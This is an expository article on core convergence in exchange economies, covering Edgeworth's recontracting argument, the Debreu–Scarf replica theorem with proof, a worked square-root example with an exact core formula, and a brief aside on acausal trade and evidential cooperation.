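# Core convergence: when trade among many agents settles on market prices

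## Exchange, the core and competitive prices

Core convergence is a result in economic theory about how bargaining changes as the number of traders grows. When two people barter, many different deals would leave both better off, and their tastes and possessions don't single one out. The economist Francis Ysidro Edgeworth conjectured in 1881 that extra traders rule out more and more of these deals, until only those that people would reach by buying and selling at market prices remain. Economists call the surviving deals the core. Gérard Debreu and Herbert Scarf proved a general version of the conjecture in 1963 for economies that grow by copying their members, and Robert Aumann proved another in 1964 for a market with a continuum of traders. A newer literature in decision theory describes cooperation among agents who cannot communicate at all, where it is much less clear what would set the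 terms.

### The definitions

The setting is an *exchange economy*, in which traders swap goods they own and produce nothing. Trader $i$ starts with an *endowment* $\omega_i$, a bundle that lists how much of each good the trader owns. Traders have preferences over bundles, and $y \succ_i x$ means trader $i$ strictly prefers $y$ to $x$. An economy with $m$ traders is the list of pairs $(\omega_i, \succ_i)$ for $i = 1, \dots, m$.

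An *allocation* divides the total endowment among the traders. It is a list of bundles $x = (x_1, \dots, x_m)$ with

$$\sum_{i=1}^m x_i = \sum_{i=1}^m \omega_i,$$

so that, for every good, the amounts people end up with add up to the amounts they brought.

A *coalition* is any nonempty group of traders, $\emptyset \neq S \subseteq \{1, \dots, m\}$. It may be one person, everyone, or anything in between. In the notation of Border (2006), in *Core of a replica economy*, a coalition $S$ *blocks* the allocation $x$ if there are bundles $y_i$ for its members such that

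$$\sum_{i \in S} y_i = \sum_{i \in S} \omega_i \quad \text{and} \quad y_i \succ_i x_i \text{ for every } i \in S.$$

In words, the members could leave with what they own, trade only among themselves, and all do better than under $x$. They do so "as if the other traders were not present", in the phrase of Aumann (1964), in *Markets with a Continuum of Traders*, which means that outsiders can neither help them nor punish them. The *core* is the set of allocations that no coalition blocks:

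$$\text{Core} = \{x : \text{no coalition } S \text{ blocks } x\}.$$

A *competitive equilibrium*, also called a Walrasian equilibrium after Léon Walras, consists of prices $p$, one for each good, and an allocation $x$. Writing $p \cdot x_i$ for the cost of a bundle, every trader must satisfy

$$p \cdot x_i \le p \cdot \omega_i, \quad \text{and} \quad y \succ_i x_i \text{ implies } p \cdot y > p \cdot \omega_i.$$

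Each trader can pay for their bundle by selling their endowment, and any bundle they would prefer costs more than their endowment is worth. Since $x$ is an allocation, demand equals supply for every good.

### Two traders in a box

The square-root example has two traders, A and B, and two goods. A owns one unit of good 1, B owns one unit of good 2, and both get utility $\sqrt{xy}$ from $x$ units of good 1 and $y$ units of good 2. Without trade, both have utility zero, since each good is worthless without the other.

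Economists draw such a case as an *Edgeworth box*, a rectangle as wide as the total supply of good 1 and as tall as the total supply of good 2. Each point in the box is an allocation, with A's bundle measured across and up from the bottom left corner and B's measured across and down from the top right. Here the box is a unit square, and the endowment is the bottom right corner. Each trader has an indifference curve through every point, which joins the bundles that the trader ranks equal. If the two curves cross at a point, both traders prefer the allocations in the lens between the curves, so they have reason to go on trading. There is no such lens if the curves only touch.

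In the square-root example the touching points form the diagonal. If A holds $(x, y)$, then B holds $(1-x, 1-y)$, and because a geometric mean never exceeds an arithmetic mean,

$$\sqrt{xy} + \sqrt{(1-x)(1-y)} \;\le\; \frac{x+y}{2} + \left(1 - \frac{x+y}{2}\right) = 1,$$

with equality only when $x = y$. From any point off the diagonal, then, the traders can move to a point on it that both prefer. On the diagonal, A holds $(t, t)$ and B holds $(1-t, 1-t)$; their utilities are $t$ and $1-t$, and whatever one gains the other loses.

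In Shapley and Shubik's *Concepts and Theories of Pure Competition* (1963), the *contract curve* is the part of this efficient set where neither side could do better by refusing to trade. For two traders it is also the core, because the only possible coalitions are A alone, B alone and the pair. In the square-root example, refusing to trade yields zero, so the contract curve is the whole diagonal, from $t = 0$, where B takes everything, to $t = 1$, where A takes everything.

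Trade at market prices would lead to a single point on it. A trader with this utility function spends half their wealth on each good. A's wealth is $p_1$, so A keeps half a unit of good 1. B's wealth is $p_2$, so B buys $p_2 / (2p_1)$ units of it. These amounts add up to the one available unit only if $p_1 = p_2$, so each trader ends with half a unit of each good.

But two traders need not settle on the competitive outcome. If A holds out for $t = 0.9$, B must choose between 0.1 and nothing. To get the competitive outcome with two traders, Shapley and Shubik have to bring in an "omniscient referee" who announces the right prices, and allow the traders only to buy and sell at them. They also consider a rule under which one trader names a price and the other must take it. This also gives a definite outcome, but it favours the price-setter and generally lies off the contract curve, so both traders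 could still gain by renegotiating. Free bargaining, their third case, gives only the range of possible outcomes.

### What Edgeworth argued

Edgeworth (1881), in *Mathematical Psychics*, illustrated two-person exchange with Robinson Crusoe and Friday, who bargain over labour and wages. Both want to settle on the contract curve, but at opposite ends. Edgeworth called the resulting deadlock the characteristic evil of indeterminate contract, and thought that "higgling dodges and designing obstinacy", which no theory predicts, break it in practice.

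Competition enters through *recontracting*. A contract needs the consent of everyone in it, but someone can recontract, dropping an existing deal to make a better one elsewhere, without the consent of the partners in the old deal. An auctioneer does this when a higher bid comes in. A final settlement is one that no recontracting can upset, and the set of final settlements is now called the core. Contract is indeterminate when there are many final settlements. Edgeworth asked how far contract is indeterminate. He answered that it is indeterminate without competition, perfectly determinate with perfect competition, and in between becomes less indeterminate as competition becomes more perfect.

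The argument starts by giving Crusoe and Friday each an identical twin. The two pairs cannot settle at different points on the contract curve, because the Crusoe and the Friday with the worse deals would leave their partners to trade with each other. They also cannot settle near either end of the curve. If the Fridays are taking almost all the gains, one Friday and both Crusoes can make a separate deal that benefits all three, and the Friday left out has to come back with a better offer. The same reasoning applies if the Crusoes are taking almost all the gains. Adding a third pair rules out more of the curve, but for any number of traders "short of the practically infinite" some of it remains.

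Besides large numbers, Edgeworth's competitive field requires free communication throughout, as if the traders stood at one point or were "connected by telephones". Each trader must also be able to spread their dealings over many partners and recontract without a third party's permission. When one of these conditions fails, terms may be as indeterminate among many traders as between two. For example, if no servant can work for two masters and no master can employ two servants, wages stay open to bargaining however many masters and servants there are. *Mathematical Psychics* also describes 1,000 people in associations of 100, where all the members of an association contract with one another, and the terms are no more determinate than in a field of ten individuals. Edgeworth expected trade unions and cooperatives to spread, and with them a demand for some principle of arbitration, which *Mathematical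 Psychics* finds in utilitarianism.

According to HET Website's *Edgeworth's Conjecture*, Edgeworth's traders never take a price as given, however many of them there are. They only make and break deals, and the results come to match those of a price system. In an 1884 article, Edgeworth contrasted Jevons's method of starting from "the fact of price" with deducing both the existence of a price and its uniformity from self-interested dealing. Hildenbrand writes in *Francis Ysidro Edgeworth* that the novelty was to measure the degree of competition by the number of agents, so that perfect competition becomes a property of a sequence of growing economies.

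### From the contract curve to the core

This work had no successors for almost eighty years. In his Nobel lecture, *Economic Theory in the Mathematical Mode*, Debreu (1983) dates the revival to 1959, when Martin Shubik connected the contract curve with a concept from game theory.

Donald Gillies and Lloyd Shapley introduced the word "core" at Princeton while studying an older and more complicated account of stable coalitions by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. According to Aumann, Shapley developed the core as a solution in its own right in lectures in the autumn of 1953, the year of Gillies's dissertation. Shubik was the member of their circle who was supposed to know some economics. Gordon (2000), in *Contextualizing "Edgeworth Market Games"*, quotes Shubik's recollection of remarking in conversation that the idea, along with the device of copying all the players, "was already in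 Edgeworth (1881)".

Shubik's 1959 paper, *Edgeworth Market Games*, proved convergence for the special case where players can transfer utility to one another like money. Shubik suspected that the result was far more general and, according to the account Gordon quotes, knew that someone else would have to prove it. Scarf made the first extension in 1962. In 1963, Debreu and Scarf proved convergence for any number of goods and any fixed number of types of trader, whereas Edgeworth and Shubik had worked with two goods and two types.

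### Competitive equilibria are always in the core

Half of the relation between prices and the core takes only a few lines, and both Border and Aumann give the argument. Let $(p, x)$ be a competitive equilibrium, and suppose that some coalition $S$ blocks $x$ with bundles $y_i$. Every member prefers $y_i$ to $x_i$. By the definition of equilibrium, a bundle that a trader prefers costs more than the trader's endowment is worth:

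$$p \cdot y_i > p \cdot \omega_i \quad \text{for every } i \in S.$$

Adding up over the coalition gives

$$p \cdot \sum_{i \in S} y_i \;>\; p \cdot \sum_{i \in S} \omega_i.$$

But the coalition can only redistribute its own endowments, so the two sums are the same bundle and must cost the same. Therefore no coalition blocks $x$.

In the square-root example, with both prices equal to 1, every trader's endowment is worth 1. A bundle that gives utility above one half must be worth more than 1, since $x + y \ge 2\sqrt{xy}$. A coalition of 50 traders owns goods worth 50 but would need goods worth more than 50 to give every member utility above one half.

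The proof holds for any number of traders, however similar or different they are, and whatever the shape of their indifference curves. When $S$ is the set of all traders, it shows that no reallocation makes everybody better off, which is a version of the first welfare theorem. The proof does not show that an equilibrium exists. Existence requires separate assumptions, and without them the statement may be true only because there is no equilibrium for it to apply to.

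### Why the converse is harder

The converse, that every core allocation is a competitive equilibrium for some prices, is false with two traders. For example, the allocation where A holds $(0.9, 0.9)$ and B holds $(0.1, 0.1)$ is in the core. At that point both traders would exchange small amounts of the two goods one for one, so any equilibrium prices would have to be equal. At prices of 1, each trader's endowment is worth 1, but A's bundle costs 1.8 and B's costs 0.2. The allocation would be an equilibrium only after a transfer of 0.8 in wealth from B to A.

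The problem here is with the budgets, not the prices. As Debreu recounts, under suitable conditions every efficient allocation has a price vector at which all traders are content with what they hold, provided each has a budget equal to the value of those holdings. A competitive allocation must also satisfy $p \cdot x_i = p \cdot \omega_i$, meaning that each trader's final bundle is worth exactly what the trader brought. Bargaining power shows up as a gap between the two sides of this equation. A proof of core convergence must show that when there are many traders, the threat of some group to leave closes the gap for everyone.

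A division of two goods between two traders is a list of four numbers, and among 200 traders it is a list of 400. Aumann points out that because the dimension changes as the market grows, it is unclear what it means for the core to "approach" the equilibria. One way around this is to add only exact copies of existing traders, and another is to start with infinitely many traders. In finite markets the core usually contains allocations that are not equilibria, so the exact converse, that every core allocation is an equilibrium, generally holds only in the limit.

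The two concepts also describe very different behaviour. In the competitive model, as Shapley and Shubik observe, people know little beyond the prices and cannot cooperate, whereas the core assumes free information and unlimited freedom to collude. If both lead to the same allocations in a large market, an economist can predict the competitive outcome without assuming that anyone takes prices as given. Economists had long believed something similar about free competition, but von Neumann and Morgenstern, whom Aumann quotes, complained that nobody had yet turned such "very valuable surmises" into results.

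### Trade without contact

*Acausal trade* is cooperation between agents who cannot interact, in which each benefits the other because it predicts that the other will do the same. For example, two civilizations might be too far apart ever to exchange signals, but each cares about what happens in both regions. Each has two units of a resource, and because of local conditions, a unit can add either 1 to its owner's goals or 3 to the other's. Each civilization gets 2 if both spend their units on their own goals, and 6 if both spend them on the other's. An agent that counts only the causal effects of its choice will keep its units, since giving them up brings nothing back. The argument for giving is that each civilization can work out how the other reasons, so if one would cheat, the other will foresee it and give nothing. Decision theorists disagree about whether this argument is good.

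*Evidential cooperation in large worlds* (ECL), which Caspar Oesterheld introduced in 2017, applies related reasoning to a universe with a vast number of agents, some of whom think about such choices in similar ways. Each of these agents treats its own decision to help agents with different goals as evidence that they have decided to help too. An agent may receive help from someone other than the agent it helped, as when A benefits B, B benefits C and C benefits A. The case for ECL depends on how strongly the decisions of such different agents correlate, which is contested.

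If the reasoning does work, the full swap is still not the only arrangement that beats isolation. If the first civilization gives one unit and the second gives both, the first ends with 7 and the second with 3, and each would have only 2 alone. Moving between the two arrangements makes one side worse off, as with Crusoe and Friday. With very many such agents, does something like a market price set the terms, so that what each gives and receives depends on what it has and how scarce that is? Or do the terms remain a *negotiated split*, set by some rule of division or by bargaining power? In Edgeworth's argument, large numbers lead to prices because agents make offers, refuse them and leave for better partners. Agents who cannot communicate can do none of these things openly.

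## A worked example of a core that shrinks

In the square-root example with one trader of each type, the core contains every allocation that gives A a share $t$ of both goods, for $t$ from 0 to 1, but only $t = 1/2$ is competitive. A *replica economy* has $n$ A's and $n$ B's with the same endowments and the same utility $\sqrt{xy}$. In this example, its core has an exact formula for every $n$.

### What a coalition can achieve

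Suppose that $a$ A's and $b$ B's trade only among themselves. They own $a$ units of good 1 and $b$ units of good 2. However they divide these goods, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the sum of their utilities:

$$\sum_i \sqrt{x_i y_i} \;\le\; \sqrt{\sum_i x_i}\,\sqrt{\sum_i y_i} \;=\; \sqrt{ab}.$$

They reach the limit if everyone holds the two goods in the same proportion, $a$ to $b$. A member who takes a tenth of both pooled goods then has utility $\sqrt{ab}/10$, and other fractions work the same way, so the members can divide a total utility of $\sqrt{ab}$ among themselves however they like. Kargin (2018), in *Uncertainty of the Shapley Value*, analyses the same market with apples and bread, and assumes that traders can transfer utility to one another. They need no separate means of transfer in this example, because handing over the same fraction of both goods has the same effect.

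In a core allocation, all the A's must be equally well off, and so must all the B's. To see why, take the worst-off A and the worst-off B. They could leave together and share a utility of 1, so they must already have at least 1 between them. But all $2n$ traders together can have at most $\sqrt{n \cdot n} = n$, which means that an average A and an average B have at most 1 between them. The worst-off traders can only do as well as the average if everyone of their type gets the same. (Border proves this equal treatment property for a much wider class of preferences.)

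The total must therefore be exactly $n$, which requires every trader to hold equal amounts of the two goods. Each A ends with $t$ units of each good and each B with $1-t$ units of each, so the single number $t$ still describes any core allocation, however many traders there are.

Under such an allocation, the members of the coalition have a total utility of $at + b(1-t)$. They can block it exactly when

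$$at + b(1-t) < \sqrt{ab}.$$

If the inequality holds, the members can leave, produce the larger total and share the surplus so that all of them gain. Otherwise, there is no surplus, and at least one member would do no better than before.

### Which shares survive

Moving everything to one side, the condition factors:

$$at + b(1-t) - \sqrt{ab} \;=\; \left(\sqrt{a} - \sqrt{b}\right)\left(t\sqrt{a} - (1-t)\sqrt{b}\right) \;<\; 0.$$

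A product is negative only when its two factors have opposite signs. Suppose $t$ is below one half, so that the A's have the worse deal. Then the coalition can block $t$ exactly when

$$1 < \frac{a}{b} < \left(\frac{1-t}{t}\right)^2.$$

The coalition must contain more A's than B's, but not too many more. At $t = 0.4$, for example, the ratio of A's to B's must be less than $(0.6/0.4)^2 = 2.25$. Two A's and one B can therefore block this share, but three A's and one B cannot, because they have so little of good 2 that their total utility would fall from 1.8 to 1.73. A coalition with equal numbers of A's and B's gains nothing, because it is a smaller copy of the whole economy.

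When $t$ is close to one half, the upper limit is close to 1, and blocking takes a coalition that is almost balanced. The most nearly balanced coalition with a surplus of A's consists of all $n$ A's and all but one of the B's, for a ratio of $n/(n-1)$. If this coalition can't block a share below one half, no coalition can. The lowest share in the core is therefore the $t$ at which

$$\frac{n}{n-1} = \left(\frac{1-t}{t}\right)^2.$$

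Solving for $t$, and using the symmetry between the two types to get the upper end, gives the whole core:

$$\frac{\sqrt{n-1}}{\sqrt{n} + \sqrt{n-1}} \;\le\; t \;\le\; \frac{\sqrt{n}}{\sqrt{n} + \sqrt{n-1}}.$$

(For $n = 1$ there is no B to spare, and the formula correctly gives the full range from 0 to 1.) The width of the core is the difference between the two ends:

$$\frac{\sqrt{n} - \sqrt{n-1}}{\sqrt{n} + \sqrt{n-1}} = \left(\sqrt{n} - \sqrt{n-1}\right)^2 = \frac{1}{\left(\sqrt{n} + \sqrt{n-1}\right)^2} \approx \frac{1}{4n}.$$

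The approximation works because $\sqrt{n-1}$ is nearly the same as $\sqrt{n}$ when $n$ is large, so that the last denominator is close to $(2\sqrt{n})^2$.

| Traders of each type | Lowest $t$ in the core | Highest $t$ in the core | Width | $1/(4n)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.414 | 0.586 | 0.172 | 0.125 |
| 3 | 0.449 | 0.551 | 0.101 | 0.083 |
| 10 | 0.487 | 0.513 | 0.0263 | 0.0250 |
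| 100 | 0.4987 | 0.5013 | 0.00251 | 0.00250 |

Adding a second trader of each type removes more than four fifths of the bargaining range. After that, doubling the number of traders roughly halves what is left. Debreu mentions an example, published by Shapley and Shubik in 1969, in which the core also shrinks like the inverse of the number of agents. Some room for bargaining remains for every finite $n$, and only $t = 1/2$ belongs to the core for all $n$.

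### Two A's leave with one B

With two traders of each type and $t = 0.4$, just below the range in the table, each A has 0.4 units of each good and each B has 0.6. Two A's and one B then have a total utility of $0.4 + 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.4$, but they could reach $\sqrt{2 \times 1} \approx 1.414$ by trading only among themselves. If they share the extra 0.014 equally, each gains a little under 0.005.

| | Units of good 1 | Units of good 2 | Utility | Utility before |
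|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each A in the coalition | 0.572 | 0.286 | 0.405 | 0.4 |
| The B in the coalition | 0.855 | 0.428 | 0.605 | 0.6 |
| The other B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |

Good 2 is scarcer inside the coalition than in the economy as a whole, so all three members hold twice as much of good 1 as of good 2. Each A gives up some good 2 and keeps more of good 1. The gains are tiny, but blocking requires only that every member gain something.

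The other B loses everything, despite being identical to the B who left with the A's, since traders can stop dealing with someone without that person's consent. But the core does not predict that one B will end up with nothing, because that outcome would not last either. The excluded B and either A together have only 0.405 but could produce a utility of 1. The B could offer the A 0.45, for example, and keep 0.55. The other B would then have to match the offer or lose the remaining A. Once both A's have 0.45, no coalition can improve on the result, because two A's and one B would already have 1.45, more than the 1.414 they could get by leaving.

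So the threat of exclusion moves the terms. Each B would like to hold out for 0.6, but the two A's can trade with just one B, so the B's have to compete for that place. Above $t = 0.586$, the A's compete for the B's instead. Within the core, everyone trades, and excluding any one of them would not benefit all the others.

### Trading less at the same price

HET Website draws a similar coalition in an Edgeworth box, with two Robinsons and a Friday in place of the A's and the B. The three trade among themselves and leave out the other Friday. The Friday who joins keeps exactly the bundle he had before, and the Robinsons split what is left. Keeping his bundle fixed makes the picture easy to draw, but it misses some of the coalitions that work. In the square-root example with $t = 0.3$, the B would keep 0.7 units of each good, and each A would get 0.65 of good 1 and 0.15 of good 2, for a utility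 of 0.312 instead of 0.3. With $t = 0.4$, the same method gives each A 0.7 of good 1 and 0.2 of good 2, for a utility of 0.374, which is less than the 0.4 they get by staying.

HET Website infers from a failure of this kind that the allocation is in the core of the four-person economy. That doesn't follow, since the members of a coalition can redistribute all their goods among themselves, and at $t = 0.4$ they all gain by doing so. With $n$ traders of each type, the simple recipe only rules out shares below $(n-1)/(2n-1)$, which is 1/3 for $n = 2$. But this limit also rises towards one half as $n$ grows, so the recipe still shows that the core converges, although it overstates the size of the core along the way.

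The recipe also helps explain where prices come from. At $t = 0.4$, each A pays 0.6 units of good 1 for 0.4 units of good 2, a rate of 1.5 to one. This is more of good 2 than an A wants at that rate. Given the choice, an A would spend half a unit of good 1 on a third of a unit of good 2, and end with a utility of 0.408. Six A's can cut their purchases to that amount by leaving with only five B's. Each B can still sell 0.4 units of good 2 for 0.6 units of good 1, and the two units of good 2 on sale come to a third of a unit per A.

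At $t = 1/2$ the rate is one to one, and an A would choose to buy exactly half a unit at that rate. Leaving out a B would force the A's to buy less than they want. Both sides are content with how much they trade at the going rate, so the competitive allocation stays in the core. At any other $t$, one side would rather trade less, and in a large enough economy it can do so by dropping a few partners. At $t = 0.49$, the smallest economy where a coalition can block has 14 traders of each type.

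### How much the others would miss a trader

There is another way to read the limits of the core. All $2n$ traders together have a total utility of $n$. If one B were missing, the rest could still reach $\sqrt{n(n-1)}$. In the core, then, a B can't get more than the difference, or the others would do better to leave that B out:

$$1 - t \;\le\; n - \sqrt{n(n-1)} \;=\; \frac{\sqrt{n}}{\sqrt{n} + \sqrt{n-1}}.$$

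This is the same limit as before. Each added copy of a trader makes that trader easier to replace, which weakens their bargaining power. A lone A has nobody to trade with except the lone B, so B can demand up to the full utility of 1. With two of each type, the others would lose 0.586 without one of the B's, and with 100 of each they would lose only 0.501.

Kargin studies these contributions through the *Shapley value*, the average amount that a trader adds to the total if everyone joins the market one at a time in random order. In a large market with equal numbers of both types, it is one half, the same as the competitive share. Kargin asks whether the Shapley value is a reliable guide to what a trader will actually get, and measures this by the variance of the trader's contribution across the different orders. The variance falls to zero as the market grows, because almost any large random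 group contains nearly equal numbers of A's and B's. By this measure, the Shapley value becomes a reliable guide in large markets.

Copying traders doesn't always make them replaceable, though. In *core in a replicated economy*, a question on Economics Stack Exchange, someone solves an exercise with the same endowments but utility $\min\{x, y\}$, and asks why the core fails to shrink. The goods are now useful only in matched pairs, like left and right shoes. A coalition of $a$ A's and $b$ B's can reach a total utility of $\min\{a, b\}$, which is never more than $at + b(1-t)$, so no coalition can block any $t$ from 0 to 1. However many traders there are, removing one B lowers the total utility the group can reach by a full unit, because one of the A's then has no partner.

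As the reply points out, this is consistent with core convergence, since every efficient allocation in that economy is already competitive. If the two prices add up to 1 and good 1 costs $t$, an A can afford exactly $t$ units of each good. The core consists of competitive equilibria from the start, but there is a range of them, and adding traders doesn't narrow it.

The square-root example is also extreme in that its traders have nothing of value unless they trade, which leaves two of them a lot to bargain over. Ohio State University's *Cooperative Game Theory*, a set of lecture notes, works through a milder case with the same preferences, where one type starts with two units of good 1 and one of good 2, and the other type with the reverse. The competitive outcome gives everyone 1.5 units of both goods. Refusing to trade is as good as having 1.414 units of both, so with one trader of each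 type, the core gives each trader between 1.414 and 1.586 units of both. With two of each type, the range narrows to between 1.472 and 1.528. The coalition that sets the lower limit again consists of all the traders of one type and all but one of the other.

These milder endowments also fit the general theorem better. According to *Stronger core results with multidimensional prices* (2026), Debreu and Scarf's assumptions include strictly positive endowments, meaning that every trader starts with some of every good. In the square-root example, the A's and B's each start with none of one good, so the proof of convergence there comes from the formula rather than the general theorem.

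## The Debreu–Scarf theorem for replicated economies

The Debreu–Scarf theorem places very few restrictions on people's preferences, while the formula for the core in the square-root example depends on one convenient utility function. Debreu recalls that he and Scarf found the proof in December 1961 on the drive from the San Francisco airport to Palo Alto, each contributing one key idea in a single sentence.

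### The theorem

Take an economy with $m$ traders, treat each of them as a type, and let the $n$th replica contain $n$ copies of each. The theorem assumes four things about every type $i$:

- *Continuity*: if the trader prefers $y$ to $x$, small enough changes to either bundle leave that preference in place.
- *Strict convexity*: if $y$ is at least as good as $x$ and differs from it, any mixture of the two is better than $x$.
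- *Insatiability*: for every bundle, some other bundle is better.
- *Positive endowments*: the trader starts with some of every good.

Suppose that $x = (x_1, \dots, x_m)$ is an allocation of the original economy and that, for every $n$, the allocation that gives $x_i$ to every trader of type $i$ is in the core of the $n$th replica. Then there are prices $p$ at which $x$ is a competitive equilibrium.

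An allocation that stays in the core of every replica is called an *Edgeworth equilibrium*, a term that Border credits to Aliprantis, Brown and Burkinshaw. Every competitive equilibrium is an Edgeworth equilibrium, because the same prices clear the market however many copies there are, and no coalition can block the result. The theorem proves the converse, that every Edgeworth equilibrium is competitive. Starr (2010) points out in *Bargaining and equilibrium* that the cores are also nested, since a coalition that can block in one replica also exists in every larger one. As $n$ grows, the core therefore shrinks to the set of competitive equilibria.

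### Equal treatment

In the $n$th replica, an allocation is a list of $nm$ bundles, but the theorem describes it with only $m$. Equal treatment justifies this. Suppose that a core allocation gives the $q$th trader of type $i$ the bundle $x_{iq}$, and that in at least one type the bundles differ. Form a coalition with one trader of each type, always choosing the one with the worst bundle by that type's own preferences. Offer each member the average bundle of their type,

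$$\bar{x}_i = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{q=1}^n x_{iq}.$$

The coalition can afford this, because the averages add up to what one trader of each type owns:

$$\sum_{i=1}^m \bar{x}_i = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^m \sum_{q=1}^n x_{iq} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^m n\omega_i = \sum_{i=1}^m \omega_i.$$

By strict convexity, the average is better than the worst bundle in any type whose bundles differ. In the other types it is the same bundle as before. So somebody gains and nobody loses. If everyone likes more of every good, those who gain can pass a little to the rest, so that all members gain and the coalition blocks. (Without that extra assumption, the argument needs a definition of blocking under which it is enough that one member gains and none loses.)

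### From preferred trades to prices

The rest of the proof works with *net trades*, which list what a trader receives as positive numbers and what the trader gives up as negative ones. Let

$$P_i = \{z : \omega_i + z \succ_i x_i\}$$

be the net trades that would leave a trader of type $i$ better off than under $x$. Let $P$ be the convex hull of all these sets together, meaning every weighted average $\sum_i \alpha_i z_i$ with $z_i \in P_i$, $\alpha_i \ge 0$ and $\sum_i \alpha_i = 1$. One trade per type is enough here, because convex preferences make each $P_i$ convex.

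If $x$ is in the core of every replica, $P$ cannot contain zero. The weights can be read as the shares of each type in a coalition, so if the weighted average is zero, what some members receive is exactly what others give up. One example is the coalition of two A's and one B that blocks $t = 0.4$ in the square-root example. Each A makes the net trade $(-0.428, 0.286)$ and the B makes the net trade $(0.855, -0.572)$. With weights of 2/3 and 1/3, these average to zero, up to rounding.

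Suppose, then, that $\sum_i \alpha_i z_i = 0$. If all the weights are fractions with a common denominator $n$, so that $\alpha_i = k_i/n$, a coalition with $k_i$ traders of each type $i$ can carry out the trades, since

$$\sum_i k_i z_i = n \sum_i \alpha_i z_i = 0.$$

The $n$th replica has enough traders to form the coalition, and every member is better off than under $x$. So it blocks $x$, which contradicts the assumption.

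The weights may be irrational, and then no coalition has exactly the right proportions. The solution in Starr (2010), in *Lecture Notes for February 22*, is to pick a large number $k$, round each $k\alpha_i$ up to the next whole number $\lceil k\alpha_i \rceil$, and scale down each member's trade to make up for the extra people. The trades still balance:

$$\sum_i \lceil k\alpha_i \rceil \cdot \frac{k\alpha_i}{\lceil k\alpha_i \rceil} z_i = k \sum_i \alpha_i z_i = 0,$$

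where the sum runs over the types with positive weight. As $k$ grows, the scaling factors approach 1, and by continuity the members eventually prefer the scaled trades to $x$ as well. Border instead replaces the weights with nearby fractions, in a way that leaves a small surplus of every good for the members to share. Both methods need large numbers for the same reason. A small economy may have no coalition with suitable proportions, whereas a large enough replica has one that is close enough.

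Since $P$ is convex and does not contain zero, the separating hyperplane theorem applies. With two goods, it provides a straight line through the origin that has all of $P$ on one side of it. In general, there is a vector $p \neq 0$ with $p \cdot z \ge 0$ for every $z$ in $P$. If $p$ is a list of prices, this means that no trader can make a profit on a trade that they would also prefer:

$$y \succ_i x_i \text{ implies } p \cdot y \ge p \cdot \omega_i. \qquad (1)$$

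By insatiability some bundle is better than $x_i$, and by strict convexity so is any mixture of that bundle with $x_i$, so there are preferred bundles arbitrarily close to $x_i$. All of them cost at least $p \cdot \omega_i$, and therefore $p \cdot x_i \ge p \cdot \omega_i$. The bundles $x_i$ add up to the same total as the endowments $\omega_i$, so if one type's bundle were worth more than its endowment, another's would be worth less, which the inequality rules out. Hence $p \cdot x_i = p \cdot \omega_i$ for every type.

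In a small economy, bargaining power can leave a trader with a bundle worth more or less than their endowment at the prices that support the allocation. The Debreu–Scarf theorem rules out this gap for allocations that are in the core of every replica. The second welfare theorem also uses a hyperplane to find prices for an efficient allocation, but it allows the gap. Urai and Murakami, who extend the Debreu–Scarf theorem to economies with infinitely many traders and goods, describe the step from the welfare theorem to Debreu–Scarf as strengthening efficiency to membership in the core of every replica. The Debreu–Scarf proof measures trades from each person's endowment, so its hyperplane has to pass through the point of no trade.

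### From quasi-equilibrium to equilibrium

Condition (1) guarantees only that a preferred bundle costs at least as much as the endowment, but in a competitive equilibrium it must cost strictly more. Economists call this weaker state a *quasi-equilibrium*. Suppose that $y \succ_i x_i$ and $p \cdot y = p \cdot \omega_i$. Because the trader owns some of every good, some bundle $w$ is worth less than the endowment. Mixing a little of $w$ into $y$ gives a bundle that costs less than $p \cdot \omega_i$, and by continuity the trader still prefers it to $x_i$. This contradicts (1), so $x$ is a competitive equilibrium.

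This last step uses the assumption of positive endowments, and without it the theorem can fail. Suppose type A owns one unit of good 2 and has utility $y - x^2$, so A's dislike good 1. Type B owns one unit of good 1 and has utility $\sqrt{x} + \sqrt{y}$. The B's have nothing that the A's want, so there is no trade, and no coalition can improve on that in any replica. But no prices support this outcome. At any positive price for good 1, a B would sell some of it to buy good 2, which no A would supply. At a price of zero, a B would demand unlimited amounts of good 1. The outcome is a quasi-equilibrium with good 1 at a price of zero, where the B's have no wealth and so no cheaper bundle to move towards.

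Such cases can't arise if everyone wants more of every good, because all prices are then positive and anyone who owns anything has something to spend. Aumann makes this assumption about preferences, so he only needs every good to be present somewhere in the market.

### Where equal treatment fails

Strict convexity matters most for equal treatment. Consider two identical traders who each own one unit of both goods and can use only one good at a time, with utility equal to the larger of $x$ and $1.5y$. One takes all of good 1 and the other takes all of good 2, for utilities of 2 and 3. This allocation is in the core. Either trader would get only 1.5 alone, and the trader with 3 cannot get more. The coalition from the equal treatment proof does not help the worse-off trader, because the average bundle is one unit of each good, which both traders like less than what they have.

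Even a competitive equilibrium gives these traders different bundles. If there are five of them and good 2 costs 1.5 times as much as good 1, two traders take 2.5 units of good 1 each and the other three take 5/3 units of good 2 each, so everyone has a utility of 2.5. One bundle per type cannot describe this allocation. But if more of every good is always better, the later steps of the proof don't need convexity, because traders of the same type can make different trades within a blocking coalition. Aumann's theorem for a continuum of traders uses this.

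Equal treatment can also fail with convex preferences if there are unequal numbers of each type. With two A's and only one B in the square-root example, the three traders have a total utility of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.414$. Suppose the B gets 0.9, one A gets 0.1 and the other A gets 0.414. The worse-off A and the B cannot gain by leaving together, because they already have a total utility of 1, the most they could get by trading only with each other. There is no second B for that A to trade with, so the allocation is in the core even though one A gets about four times as much as the other.

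Equal treatment does not require exact replication. *Equitable nature of core allocations in atomless economies* (Hüsseinov, 1998) reports that Green showed in 1972 that equal treatment holds whenever the numbers of traders of each type have a common divisor of at least 2. The proof slightly modifies the earlier one. If the divisor is $d$ and treatment is unequal, the traders of each type can be sorted into groups of $d$, with at least one group whose members have different bundles. The worst-off members of the groups form a coalition, and each receives their group's average bundle. The coalition owns a fraction $1/d$ of everything, and the bundles it hands out add up to the same fraction. Green also showed that when the greatest common divisor is 1, equal treatment fails for almost all endowments. *Unequal Treatment in the Core* (Khan and Polemarchakis, 1978) likewise found that it fails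 for an open dense set of endowments, which means that there are failures arbitrarily close to any economy and that small changes do not remove them.

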